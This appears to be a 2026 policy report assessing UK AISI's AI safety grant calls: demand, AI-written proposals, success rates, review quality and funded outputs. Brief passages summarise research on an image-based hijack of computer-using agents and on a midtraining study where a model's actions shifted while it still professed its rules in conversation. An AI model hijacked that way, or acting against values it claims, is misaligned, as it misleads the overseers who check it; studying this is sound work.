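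Eligibility rules can have as large an effect. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research for the EU, received 7,710 applications for its 2027 Starting Grants for early-career scientists, up from 4,807 the year before. Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026) reports that the ERC had opened the scheme to people up to ten years past their PhD, instead of only those two to seven years past it. That doubled the length of the eligibility window, which could by itself explain much of the increase. AISI also widened eligibility between its funds by dropping the requirement for a British project lead.

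Bigger grants attract more applicants and change how much each one asks for. In 2026 a small private fund for research on corrigibility (an AI system's disposition to accept and help with human correction) suggested a maximum of $35,000 per grant. Of its roughly one hundred applicants, 21 asked for about that much. Some of them would presumably have asked for more if the maximum had been higher, which would have made total demand look larger. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a private call for alignment research, offered between $100,000 and $2 million and required no experience in alignment. OpenAI described the application as simple and advised applicants to keep the main application short. With so much money available for so little writing, even people who were unlikely to win had good reason to apply.

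The number of applications also depends on publicity, and a programme may not invite open applications at all. FAR.AI, a non-profit that funds and carries out AI safety research, describes on its *Grantmaking* page a programme with $12 million from Open Philanthropy that considered only researchers nominated by trusted experts. A count of open applications to that programme would be zero, regardless of how many researchers wanted funding.

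Applications can also outnumber applicants, since one person may submit several proposals or try again after a rejection, as the Alignment Project allowed. Repeat submissions can still be valuable. The corrigibility fund's manager turned down the first ideas of several eventual winners, who then submitted much better ones.

Finally, researchers apply more widely when their usual funders have less to give. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded its standard research grant, the R01, to 5,885 researchers in 2025, down from 7,720 the year before, according to AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*. Few medical researchers would switch to alignment as a result, but a similar fall in computer science or mathematics grants would bring more applications to a call like AISI's, even if none of the applicants had become more interested in alignment.

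### Proposals written with AI

All of the calls in this report opened after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the later ones opened when language models could write a passable proposal in minutes. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which studies how funding works, collected application numbers from 12 large funders. RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications rose 17% between 2022 and 2024 and 57% between 2022 and 2025, which implies growth of about 34% between 2024 and 2025. Increases ranged from 14% for a British Academy fellowship to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. James Wilsdon, RoRI's director, has since said that early data for 2026 suggest even faster growth, according to Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*.

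It is uncertain how much of this is due to AI. Wilsdon thinks a significant part is, because the increase began soon after ChatGPT appeared. But Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports that he and his co-author Geraint Rees also wrote that nobody can yet pinpoint the link. The ERC's figures suggest that rule changes don't explain the whole increase. Applications for its Advanced Grants rose by 37% between 2024 and 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026), and these grants go to established researchers, so the early-career window doesn't apply to them.

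Academic conferences have seen even sharper jumps. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers in both 2025 and 2026. For 2027 its committee expected 1,200 to 1,600, or many more if it did nothing. So it limited each author to five papers, published every submission under its authors' names, and required a video in which an author explains the work. The public list of submissions still shows 1,665 papers, more than double the previous year's number. Submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

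AISI wants to recruit some of these same people, since the Alignment Project funds work in complexity theory and cryptography. But unlike a grant proposal, a paper reports research that is already done. The STOC committee accepts that AI tools help people solve important open problems, so some of the extra papers are extra research. It worries that authors may not understand their own results or know what to do next. A grant funder should worry about this even more than a conference, because it pays for what the applicant does next.

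AI may also make proposals more alike. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied proposals, including rejected ones, that two large American universities submitted to NSF and NIH, and the abstracts of all the grants the two agencies awarded. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) puts the sample at about 5,700 confidential proposals and 131,000 awards. The researchers used word choice to estimate how much of each abstract a language model had written. They then measured how much each abstract differed in meaning from work the same agency had funded the year before.

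The study compared each scientist's AI-heavy proposals with the same scientist's other proposals and found that the AI-heavy ones were closer to what the agency had just funded. For NSF awards, going from low to high AI use was associated with a drop of about five places out of 100 in distinctiveness. The ideas themselves seem to have converged, not just the prose, because the distinctiveness of abstracts from 2021 barely changed when the researchers had a model rewrite them. The study can't establish that AI caused the convergence. High AI use was also associated with a success rate about four percentage points higher at NIH, but not at NSF.

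The corrigibility fund's manager also noticed that many applications resembled one another. A lot of them proposed to test whether today's language models could behave incorrigibly, which the manager thought was easy and not very interesting. Almost nobody proposed philosophical work or a mathematical treatment of the subject. The number of applications may therefore be much higher than the number of distinct ideas.

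The Alignment Project drew more applications than the systemic safety grants, which probably has more to do with opening the call to the whole world and offering up to £1 million instead of £200,000 than with AI. The systemic safety grants drew over 300 applications in late 2024. At 34% growth, the average rate at RoRI's funders, that would have risen to about 400 a year later, but the Alignment Project got over 800.

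### Success rates at other funders

AISI's success rates look low compared with those of ordinary research councils. The table compares them with the rates for standard grants from two British councils, the Medical Research Council (MRC) and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), and with those of the two large foreign funders mentioned above. The AISI rates are calculated from its published counts.

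| Programme | What the rate counts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, Systemic AI Safety Grants | Initial applications | At most 6.7% |
| AISI, Alignment Project | Short first-stage forms | At most 7.5% |
| AISI, Alignment Project | Full proposals from a shortlist | 59% |
| EPSRC standard research grants | Applications | 26% |
| MRC research grants | Applications | 23% |
| NIH R01 grants, 2025 | Individual researchers | 19% to 20% |
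| ERC Starting Grants, 2027 | Applications | About 4.8% (projected) |

The Alignment Project's success rate isn't directly comparable with those of the research councils, because the council figures cover people who were willing to write a substantial proposal. AISI never found out how many of its 800 applicants would have done so. It made 60 awards, which makes alignment research look about three times as competitive as ordinary British science. At the MRC's success rate of 23%, however, 60 awards would mean about 260 proposals. So if two-thirds of the Alignment Project's applicants would have given up when faced with a full proposal, the success rate among the rest was about the same as the MRC's. That seems plausible, given that the form was only 1,200 words.

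A rate of 7% on full proposals would mean something quite different. It would be stronger evidence of demand, because hundreds of teams would have put weeks of work into their plans. It would also be very wasteful. Pollitt and colleagues surveyed applicants, reviewers and panel members at the MRC and EPSRC and put the average cost of an application at £24,445, of which applicants bore 89%. That is only 3% of the average amount requested. But with a success rate of 23%, it takes more than four applications to produce one award, and the cost rises to about 13% of the money awarded. (Only 11% of the people they contacted replied, so these are rough estimates.)

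If all 800 of the Alignment Project's applicants had written full proposals at about £24,500 each, the total cost would have been £19.6 million, nearly three-quarters of the £27 million fund. For the 101 shortlisted applicants, the cost is about £2.5 million. Short first-stage forms also take time to write. Applicants to New Zealand's Marsden Fund spent three-quarters of their total writing time on first-stage proposals, because there were so many more of these than full proposals.

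*Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) models this waste by treating a grant call as a contest in which scientists with better ideas find it easier to write strong proposals. Each scientist chooses how much effort to put in, and the funder picks the strongest proposals. The best ideas still tend to win, but scientists work hard just to outdo one another, and most of that work produces no science. When the funder can support only a few proposals, the wasted effort in the model can be about as large as the value of the research it funds. Gross and Bergstrom suggest a lottery among proposals that meet a certain standard, which would give scientists less reason to keep polishing them.

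In the model, effort is wasteful but informative, because making a weak idea look strong takes a lot of work. If a language model does almost all of that work, applicants save time, but the funder loses this way of telling weak ideas from strong ones.

A success rate also depends on the budget. AONL attributes part of the fall in NIH's rate, from 26% or 27% in 2024, to a rule requiring NIH to pay for more multi-year grants up front, which left less money for new grants that year. OpenAI's Fast Grants had $10 million and a minimum grant of $100,000, so they could fund at most 100 grants. If 2,000 people had applied, the success rate could not have exceeded 5%, however good the proposals were.

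### How well reviewers can judge quality

Counting only good applications helps only if reviewers can recognise them, which they can to some extent. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, studied more than 130,000 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. After adjusting for each scientist's past publications, earlier grants and institution, they found that a review score one standard deviation worse (roughly the distance from the middle of the funded group to its weakest sixth) went with 7% fewer publications and 15% fewer citations.

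Those differences are modest, which suggests that quality declines gradually down a funder's ranking. But the study covers only funded projects, so it doesn't show how good the projects below the cut-off would have been, which a ministry considering a larger budget would want to know.

Reviewers do much worse when all the proposals are strong. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same NIH data, looking only at grants that had scored in the top 20%, and found that scores were a poor guide to later productivity. Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, asked 43 reviewers to assess 25 cancer research proposals under conditions like NIH's own and found essentially no agreement. Two reviewers' scores for the same proposal were no closer, on average, than two scores for different proposals. All 25 proposals had eventually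 won NIH funding, so they may have been too similar in quality for reviewers to agree on which were better.

Reviewers also tend to disagree in wider pools of applications. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a correlation of about 0.2 between reviewers of 4,000 social science proposals, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be none.

I expect reviewers to be decent at rejecting hopeless applications but bad at ranking good ones, which fits all four studies. If so, some of the 41 proposals AISI turned down at the last stage were about as good as some of the 60 it funded. Its sift of 800 short forms is harder to judge because all four studies cover longer proposals.

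### The share judged fundable

A funder can learn much more by recording the share of applications its reviewers would fund with an unlimited budget. Multiplying that share by the number of applications gives the number of fundable projects, which the definition of absorptive capacity requires. If a publicity campaign brings in 400 applications that reviewers would reject at any budget, the share falls but the number of fundable projects does not change.

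The corrigibility fund's manager read every application and thought about 75% were not promising, 15% were promising and 10% were very promising. The fund planned to give away at most $150,000, but applicants asked for over $2.4 million. The table shows how far demand exceeded the budget at different quality bars, assuming that there were 100 applicants and that the better ones asked for the average of about $30,000.

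| Quality bar | Applications | Money requested | Multiple of the maximum budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 100 | $2.4 million | 16 |
| Promising or better | About 25 | $750,000 | 5 |
| Very promising | About 10 | $300,000 | 2 |

The fund could meet at most 6% of the money requested, which is close to the share of applications that AISI's funds accepted. Its manager could apparently have spent two to five times as much on promising applications, but nowhere near the 16 times as much needed to meet every request. It is unclear whether the same is true of AISI's funds, so a success rate of 6% or 7% doesn't show how much talent went unfunded.

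The fund's ratings also changed when the manager reviewed them. The manager had an AI model independently assess 93 of the applications, then reread those where the two disagreed. After rereading, the manager demoted about 9% of the applications from promising to not promising and promoted about 4% from not promising to promising, so the share rated at least promising fell from about 25% to 20%. These ratings reflect one person's judgement, and another manager might have arrived at 10% or 40%.

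The number of applications that reviewers judge fundable is a better measure than the total, but weak applications can inflate it too, because reviewers pass some of them by mistake. Suppose 80 out of 800 applications describe good projects, and a reviewer passes 80% of the good ones and 10% of the weak ones. The reviewer will judge 136 applications fundable, but only 64 of them will be good. If people use AI to quickly write another 800 weak applications, and the reviewer passes 10% of those, the fundable total rises to 216 with the same 64 good projects.

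This may already be happening. In RoRI's data, according to Times Higher Education, only 5% of applications fell below the quality threshold for further consideration in 2025, compared with 20% in 2018. A threshold that 95% of applications pass is no use for measuring capacity, even if more pass because researchers got better. A funder would need a higher threshold or a different kind of evidence.

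Funders could rely less on the written proposal. Rees and Wilsdon want them to look more at the applicant's team and past research, and the corrigibility fund's manager held video calls with a few finalists who were hard to judge. But relying on track records favours insiders. The manager counted obviously AI-written text against an application, and regretted that this would hurt brilliant outsiders who don't know how to write a compelling application. AISI made a special effort to attract such outsiders to the Alignment Project.

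CRANE, which ran a UKRI-funded cybersecurity call, used AI to reject half of the applications before anyone had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reports that CRANE agreed to reassess all the applications after a backlash. The share of applications judged fundable in a process like that would mostly reflect how someone had set up the software.

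Even a rough estimate of the share of applications worth funding would be far more useful than what AISI has published, and it would take little work to collect. Panel members could mark each proposal as fundable or not before they learn the budget, and two people could independently read a random sample of the applications rejected at the sift to estimate how many good ones it missed. AISI's shortlists are the closest public substitute, but their length may only reflect how many proposals reviewers had time to read.

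### Willingness to enter the field

Still, an application is a sign that someone wants to join the field, and a young field needs people who do. Even a weak proposal from a statistician in a country with no alignment researchers shows interest that a funder could build on. Some of the corrigibility fund's winners had begun with a rejected idea, so it would be short-sighted to judge such applicants only by their first attempt.

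I think this is right about the long run. Someone who is interested but unprepared can't use a research grant well next year, but might after a fellowship or a few months with a good supervisor. So the count is relevant to training schemes, but much less so to a ministry deciding how much to spend on research grants now.

A count of applications also doesn't measure how interested the applicants are in alignment. Some will have wanted to work on it for years, and others will have had a chatbot write a proposal because a million pounds was on offer. The two groups probably behave differently after a rejection, so AISI could gauge interest by checking how many rejected applicants have since published anything on alignment.

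## How good was the funded work?

No official evaluation of any of these programmes had appeared by December 2026, so the best evidence of what they achieved is the research they funded.

The quality of funded work can be judged in several ways. Panel scores and a team's past work are available before any money is paid, but they only forecast how a project will go. Papers, datasets and software take longer to appear, and anyone can examine them. Use by a developer or a government takes longest, but it was AISI's own test for its systemic safety grants. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) lists the desired outcome as methods, tools and knowledge that AISI and its partners can use to protect the systems that AI will affect. Additionality is a separate question, because an excellent paper that would have appeared without the grant is not a return on it.

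AISI has named the winners of its systemic and alignment grants, so anyone can look up their earlier work. Neither AISI nor NSF has released panel scores. AISI must know much more than it has published, because Challenge Fund winners had to report to it on financial and non-financial performance metrics and attend regular progress meetings.

### Five of the systemic safety projects

The 12-month systemic projects were due to finish in February 2026, so they are the easiest to follow up. These five are not a random sample of the 20. Four have an output that is easy to find, and the fifth shows how hard it is to separate new work from old. They therefore over-represent teams that publish quickly, and the other 15 projects may have done better or worse.

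| Project | Output | Link to the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Information veracity (Oxford, McGill and Mila) | Dataset, software and conference paper | The paper acknowledges it |
| Locating photographs (Southampton, UCL and Queensland) | Test of 25 AI models | The paper acknowledges it |
| Agents that operate computers (Oxford) | Paper on a security weakness | The paper acknowledges an AISI grant |
| Disinformation after security incidents (Alan Turing Institute) | Policy report | The subject and timing match |
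| Hard choices (Oxford) | No paper identified | None |

The information veracity team built a map of the web for judging which sites are credible. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues, 2025) records the links between websites each month, along with text from their pages. For the last three months of 2024, each monthly map covers 45 to 51 million sites and at least a billion links. Misinformation often spreads between sites that link to one another, so a program that uses both links and text should judge a site's credibility better than one that uses text alone.

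The researchers tested this in two ways. In one, a program predicted the credibility score, from 0 to 1, that experts had given each of 11,520 news sites. The average error fell from 0.162 with existing methods to 0.107. Most of the gain came from the text of the pages, since the best program that used text alone had an error of 0.118.

In the other test, a program had to label each site as credible or not, and accuracy rose from 56% to 85%. Phishing lists supplied about 650,000 of the labelled sites and misinformation lists fewer than 5,000, an imbalance Kondrup and colleagues point out themselves. A program trained only on the misinformation sites scored 47% on the full test, no better than guessing, so detecting misinformation and detecting phishing seem to be different skills. The 85% mostly measures how well a program recognises phishing, and the smaller improvement on news sites is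 a better guide to what the grant achieved.

The paper appeared at KDD, a leading data-mining conference, in August 2026, and the data and software are free to download. This is a solid result for a grant of at most £200,000. AISI had described the project as developing tools to help people judge content, but the researchers did not test such a tool on users in this paper.

In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025), the Southampton team of Grainge, Waheed and colleagues tested how well 25 AI models can work out where a photograph was taken. They gave the models pictures without location data, asked for coordinates, and measured the distance to the true place. On pictures that resemble social media posts, the best model, GPT-4.1, came within a kilometre 61% of the time. On two sets of photographs from the website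 Flickr, it did so 23% and 19% of the time. On street views from around the world, it came within 100 kilometres only 12% of the time.

The 61% is a serious concern for anyone worried about stalkers, but it is less precise than it looks. About 85% of the social-media-style pictures contained some writing, which makes a place easier to identify. All 25 models' scores on this set are whole percentages, while their other scores have decimals, which suggests that the team used only 100 of the set's 1,000 pictures. If so, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, and the order of the top few models is unreliable.

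Refusals also complicate the comparison, because a model that refuses often will look less capable than it is. OpenAI's o4-mini gave no usable answer in 61% of cases across the four sets, mostly because it declined to help. Grainge and colleagues count these cases as failures, although a refusal is the safe outcome for the person in the photograph.

The team had proposed to both measure and reduce the risk. This paper only measures it, and ends with a call for safeguards. The models in it date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well be better at this.

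The Alan Turing Institute's security research centre published a report on AI and disinformation in February 2026, the month its grant was due to end. News coverage of the report does not mention the grant, but both cover the same subject, and Sam Stockwell, one of the grant's leads, works at the centre. The researchers counted at least 15 major crises with AI-driven information threats (Poland Insight, *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*). One was the 2024 murder of three girls in Southport, which was followed by riots across the UK. Regent (2026) reports in *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit* that the website that first published a false name for the suspect existed to make money. Intersec (2026) adds that chatbots have in some cases amplified misinformation to people who use them for news.

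A list of 15 crises is good evidence that such falsehoods are common. It doesn't show that AI made any of the violence worse, because people also spread false names without it. The researchers' main recommendation, which holds up either way, is a crisis plan for how the government should respond when someone uses AI to manipulate public understanding (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*). If ministers adopt one, that would be the kind of use AISI hoped for.

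In the third project, *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) showed that a doctored image can hijack an AI agent that operates a computer.

### An early result from the Alignment Project

Most Alignment Project grants are too recent to judge. AISI announced them in February 2026, so many teams have probably had less than a year to work, and some have funding until 2028. One paper from September 2026 is detailed enough to assess.

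Developers train a model to behave well by showing it examples, but they can't cover every situation. One possible remedy is alignment midtraining, in which they first train the model on many documents describing how it should behave and why. They hope the model will absorb these reasons and apply them to situations the examples didn't cover.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* introduces a game in which a model chooses a ship for each trading run. The researchers midtrained one version of the model on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained both versions on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the first version followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time, so midtraining had worked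 up to this point.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with cases that favoured the opposite motive. After this change, the charter version followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit version chose profit 46% of the time. In conversation, the charter version still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked it about its values would not have noticed the change.

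In a further experiment, the examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. Documents about all seven rules raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. Even so, compliance remained far below what a developer would need for an important rule. The gain shrank when the researchers removed demonstrations of those two rules from the documents and left only descriptions.

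The 2% result is less surprising than it seems, because those 164 examples are the only ones in which the charter and profit lead to different choices. No other examples show the model which to prefer. But real training data contain mistakes and mixed signals, and it is hard to rely on a method that so few of them can undo. The game is also fictional, the researchers shortened the later stages of training, and AI companies may do midtraining differently. The researchers conclude only that there isn't enough public evidence to say midtraining can solve the main difficulties of alignment, which seems right.

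This is useful work for outside researchers to do, because AI companies have less reason to publish a disappointing result about a method they might use themselves. But a ministry shouldn't judge a programme of about 60 projects by one paper.

### Old research under a new name

Researchers often redescribe their existing work to fit a new call. The word "safety" makes this easy because it is broad enough for a large part of computer science to qualify for a safety grant. Alur and colleagues found no single concise definition of it among the researchers at NSF's workshop. In programming languages it can mean that a program never mixes up types of data, in generative AI that a system doesn't make things up, and in aviation that aircraft don't collide.

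Some of the NSF projects from 2023 run until 2027, so it is early to judge their results. People from 14 of the first cohort's 15 institutions attended the workshop, but its published report sets out an agenda for future work and does not assess individual projects. The projects' plans are still enough to check for relabelling. Five of the 11 projects show the range. Wisconsin-Madison is working on unfamiliar data, Virginia on rare traffic situations, Illinois and South Carolina on the Simplex design, and Harvard on generative AI. Princeton is building a monitor that steps in when a robot or self-driving car is about to do something unsafe.

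Specialists in machine learning and control engineering had worked on all of these problems except Harvard's for years before the call. A critic could fairly say that NSF's ordinary programmes might have funded the projects, and that the safety label made familiar research look like a response to new dangers. But preventing a self-driving car from crashing is a safety problem, and NSF had not promised to fund alignment research, so the criticism is weaker if the projects are judged by the terms of the call.

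Some of the systemic grants are harder to defend from their titles alone. Edinburgh's Alexander Serb and Themis Prodromakis won one for an "Artificial intelligence Enabled Guide for Investment Strategies", which sounds more like a product for investors than a protection for the financial system. The AI Security Institute wrote that its projects in finance and other high-stakes sectors would map and mitigate risks. This one may do so, but how it would is unclear from the title.

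The photograph project is a clearer case because its history is public. Three of its paper's five authors had already written a January 2025 paper on whether similar models could help robots work out where they are. With the grant, they treated the same skill as a threat to privacy. Jack Stilgoe, who studies how societies govern new technology, joined them as a co-author. This mix of existing expertise, a new question and an added discipline is roughly what a funder should want.

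Chang's theory of parity also existed long before the Oxford project on hard choices. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), by another researcher, summarises Chang's view that a machine facing a hard choice should stop and wait for a human. It disputes her claim that an arbitrary pick is never acceptable in such cases. If the grant produced only another statement of the theory, AISI paid for philosophy that was already available. A way for a machine to recognise a hard choice would be new and useful, if Hawes, a roboticist, found one.

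Silverstein and Ganguli's project, funded by the Alignment Project, uses a training method that Silverstein had already developed with Bruno De Luca. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the researchers will test whether the method lets developers steer training towards aligned solutions. They will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance, which any AI company would want whether or not it cared about alignment.

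The funders intended this breadth. AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* says the systemic programme was "designed to expand the field", and AISI believes that progress on alignment will need ideas from many disciplines. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a short forum post, called the resulting agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad" because it included game theory and cognitive science. A newcomer's first project nearly always builds on what they already know, so a funder that rejected all relabelled work would also reject most newcomers.

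Both sides have a point, and the risk of funding old work relabelled as safety research depends on how a call defines its scope. The UK AI Security Institute required alignment projects to address one of its two priority questions, so an applicant had to explain how old work would help to prevent dangerous actions by AI systems. The systemic call covered the effects of AI on almost any institution, which made it much easier for an existing project to qualify with a new introduction.

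### Would the research have happened anyway?

Acknowledgements show that a grant contributed to a paper, but not how much. Kondrup and colleagues thank AISI and EPSRC for their joint grant, along with two Canadian funders, two computing providers, and EPSRC again for a fellowship and a research hub. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) acknowledges a grant from the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme and money from Canada's main science funder, its signals intelligence agency, the province of Ontario and several companies. Half a dozen programmes could each count such a paper as their own result.

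Publication dates can sometimes help show whether a grant funded a paper. The Oxford paper on computer-using agents appeared in March 2025, weeks after the systemic grants were due to start, so the researchers had probably done most of the work before the money arrived. The grant may have paid for revisions or for the next paper.

The midtraining paper also had private backing, from Coefficient Giving. But private money for alignment was limited. By Transformer's count, the Alignment Project's first round was worth more than twice what the largest philanthropic funder had spent on such work in the year before the launch. Many of the 60 teams would therefore have struggled to find the same money elsewhere. Professors with permanent posts would have done some research anyway, so the grant mainly changed what they studied. That change may be most of what the Alignment Project paid for in funding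 Bergemann and Morris.

AISI could measure additionality fairly cheaply by asking the 41 teams it shortlisted for the Alignment Project and then rejected whether they did the work anyway. If 20 of them have since done roughly what they proposed, about half of the funded work would probably have happened without the grants. The comparison would be imperfect, since the rejected proposals may have been weaker and less likely to attract other money, but it would still be much better than asking winners whether they needed the grant.

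### Did the right people choose the projects?

One published criticism of AI safety grantmakers is that they have almost no grantmaking experience at traditional foundations. A critic looked up the staff of five large private funders and found no sign that any of them had made grants outside effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The critic argued that these funders therefore rely on informal judgement instead of written scoring rules, so nobody can check their decisions against their stated aims. The funders also struggle to learn from experience, because it is hard to tell whether a paper has made a catastrophe less likely.

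This complaint was about private funders, mainly their grants for work on AI policy, and it hardly applies to panels run by research councils. EPSRC, Innovate UK and NSF are all used to running grant competitions. They are more likely to have too little experience with AI safety. A telecoms engineer can tell whether a proposal about phone networks is sound engineering, but may not know whether the danger it describes is serious.

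AISI's staff made the final choice in the systemic call, so they could correct for this, but only among the 82 proposals that the reviewers had passed. AISI's announcement names no panel member except the chair, so outsiders can't check how many of the people involved had worked on AI safety.

The Alignment Project was more like the private funders. AISI's own researchers did the initial screening. They know the subject well, but running grant competitions is not their main job. AISI published its criteria and brought in other reviewers for the full proposals, so the process was more formal than the one the critic described. It did not publish a points system. Points would make decisions easier to check, but they suit some fields better than others, because a proof about when an AI system will be honest has no measure comparable to the number of people a homelessness charity houses.

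Public funders find it as hard as private ones to learn from results. AISI is well placed to address this because it will hold both the panel's scores and the final reports for the same projects. Publishing them together, even without names, would show whether the projects its reviewers scored highly went on to do well.

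## How much more money could these calls have placed?

The best direct evidence is an appeal for donors that Geoffrey Irving (2025), AISI's chief scientist, posted on Bluesky on 27 November 2025. He wrote that he and the institute's alignment team had reviewed more than 800 applications to the Alignment Project and found about 100 "very promising", which left a funding gap of £13 million to £17 million.

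Irving's 100 proposals were almost certainly the 101 that AISI had shortlisted. If AISI kept to its timetable, it had received the full versions six weeks earlier, so he should have had detailed budgets for them. But he was asking for money, which gave him a reason to describe the proposals generously, and his team had helped the applicants improve them. His judgement that they were "very promising" was therefore well informed but not independent.

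### From £15 million to £27 million

The Alignment Project had over £15 million at its launch and over £27 million by 20 February 2026, 12 weeks after Irving's appeal. The extra £12 million equalled 71% to 92% of the gap he had described, and OpenAI gave nearly half of that extra money. One new member, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, specialises in requests like Irving's. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of private funders on the *Effective Altruism Forum*, describes it as a multi-donor fund for time-sensitive gaps that has raised about $30 million over three years.

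Good proposals may have helped bring in money, since OpenAI said its contribution would pay for more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted. But the UK government had invited other funders to join at the launch, before anyone had applied, so the pool might well have grown anyway. Ministers announced the new money at an international summit, which may have given companies another reason to pledge. Nobody has published the dates of the pledges, so some may have come before Irving's appeal.

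The sums were small compared with what private funders give. The bulletin estimates that Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million for AI safety in 2025 and would give about $1 billion in 2026, though these totals include policy work and much else besides alignment research. Even a remaining gap of £18 million (about $24 million) would be only 2.4% of the 2026 total.

A general shortage of private money therefore doesn't explain why 41 shortlisted projects got no grant from AISI. Coefficient Giving usually finds projects through its own research, so it may never have considered them, or it may have looked at some and thought them too weak. If other funders have supported a few since February, AISI's figures overstate how much good work went unfunded.

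### The cost of the unfunded shortlist

There are two simple ways to estimate what the whole shortlist would have cost. One is to add Irving's gap to the £15 million at launch. The other is to multiply the average award, £27 million divided by 60, by the 101 proposals. Both use official or public figures, but AISI has published neither result.

| Method | Cost of the shortlist | Cost per project | Still missing once the pool reached £27 million |
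|---|---|---|---|
| Launch money plus Irving's gap | £28 million to £32 million | About £0.3 million | £1 million to £5 million |
| Average award for all 101 proposals | About £45 million | £0.45 million | About £18 million |

The first method's estimate can't be the total requested by all 101 proposals. If it were, and the 60 winners received £27 million, the other 41 would have requested only £1 million to £5 million in total, or an average of £24,000 to £122,000 each. The minimum grant was £50,000 and the average winner received £450,000. Some losing proposals probably asked for less than the winners, but hardly that much less.

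Irving may have expected to reject about a third of the shortlist even with all the money he was asking for. £28 million to £32 million would pay for 62 to 71 projects at £450,000 each, and AISI went on to fund 60. If he did expect this, the later fundraising nearly made up the shortfall.

Computing credits could explain part of the difference. Irving may have counted only the cash he needed, while the £27 million may include up to £5 million of Amazon credits. Without the credits, 41 more projects at the average award would cost £15 million instead of £18 million.

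Budgets may also have grown after Irving wrote, since AISI could have agreed to longer projects with more money in the pool. Shortlisted applicants revised their budgets with AISI's help, but mostly before then. The pool may also have already passed £15 million by November. If it stood at £20 million, Irving's gap implies a total of £33 million to £37 million, which is closer to the second estimate.

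The two methods give rough bounds for a single round under that round's terms. AISI could probably have placed between £28 million and £45 million, at most about two-thirds more than it did. The upper figure assumes that all 41 unfunded proposals were good enough. If the final reviewers rejected all of them on quality, there was no unmet demand at AISI's standard. That seems unlikely, since at some point AISI had more vetted projects than money, but OpenAI's contribution may have covered most of the shortfall.

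NSF has published a figure that would answer this question, the total requested by highly rated proposals it declined. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) reports that NSF funded 62% of its highly rated proposals in 2006, down from 76% in 1997. Those it declined in 2006 had asked for $2 billion. AISI could calculate the same figure for the Alignment Project from its reviewers' scores and the applicants' budgets.

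### Beyond the shortlist

Two-thirds more is far less than ten times as much, so the table below shows how far down its list AISI would have had to go to spend larger sums if every project cost £450,000. The third row uses the share of applications that the corrigibility fund's manager initially rated promising or better. One manager's ratings are a weak basis for that row, though the two funders had similar shares of very promising applications (10% at the corrigibility fund and about 12% at AISI).

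| Projects funded | Number | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's actual awards | 60 | £27 million |
| The whole shortlist | 101 | £45 million |
| A quarter of all applications | 200 | £90 million |
| Three-quarters of all applications | 600 | £270 million |

With ten times the money, AISI would have had to fund three in every four applicants, including about 500 it had rejected based on a short form. Some of the hundred proposals just below the shortlist were probably good, since AISI read the forms quickly. But nobody has published a second reading of them, so we don't know where quality starts to fall, which could be at the 102nd proposal or the 250th.

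This arithmetic assumes that the same people apply for the same grants. A call offering £3 million over four years might attract a professor who saw no point in a one-year project, or a group willing to set up a new laboratory. The AI Security Institute allowed for awards above £1 million, but a researcher planning a large project would have had little reason to count on getting one.

Absorptive capacity is an amount per period, so longer grants raise it only if they lead to extra work, for instance by letting a team hire a doctoral student or a good postdoc. If AISI had given the same 60 teams four years of funding instead of one, it could have promised four times as much money without spending any more per year.

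Money for an organisation is easier to place than money for separate projects. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, with a $36 million grant (about £27 million). That is about as much as the Alignment Project awarded to 60 teams, though the two sums may cover different periods. A handful of organisations that size could absorb £100 million or more, but very few exist, and someone has to start the others.

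Coefficient Giving also seems to see a shortage of founders as a constraint. In September 2026 it was advertising *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives to work on problems "that no one owns". A funder with a billion dollars to give in a year would have less need for such a call if enough founders were already applying for funding.

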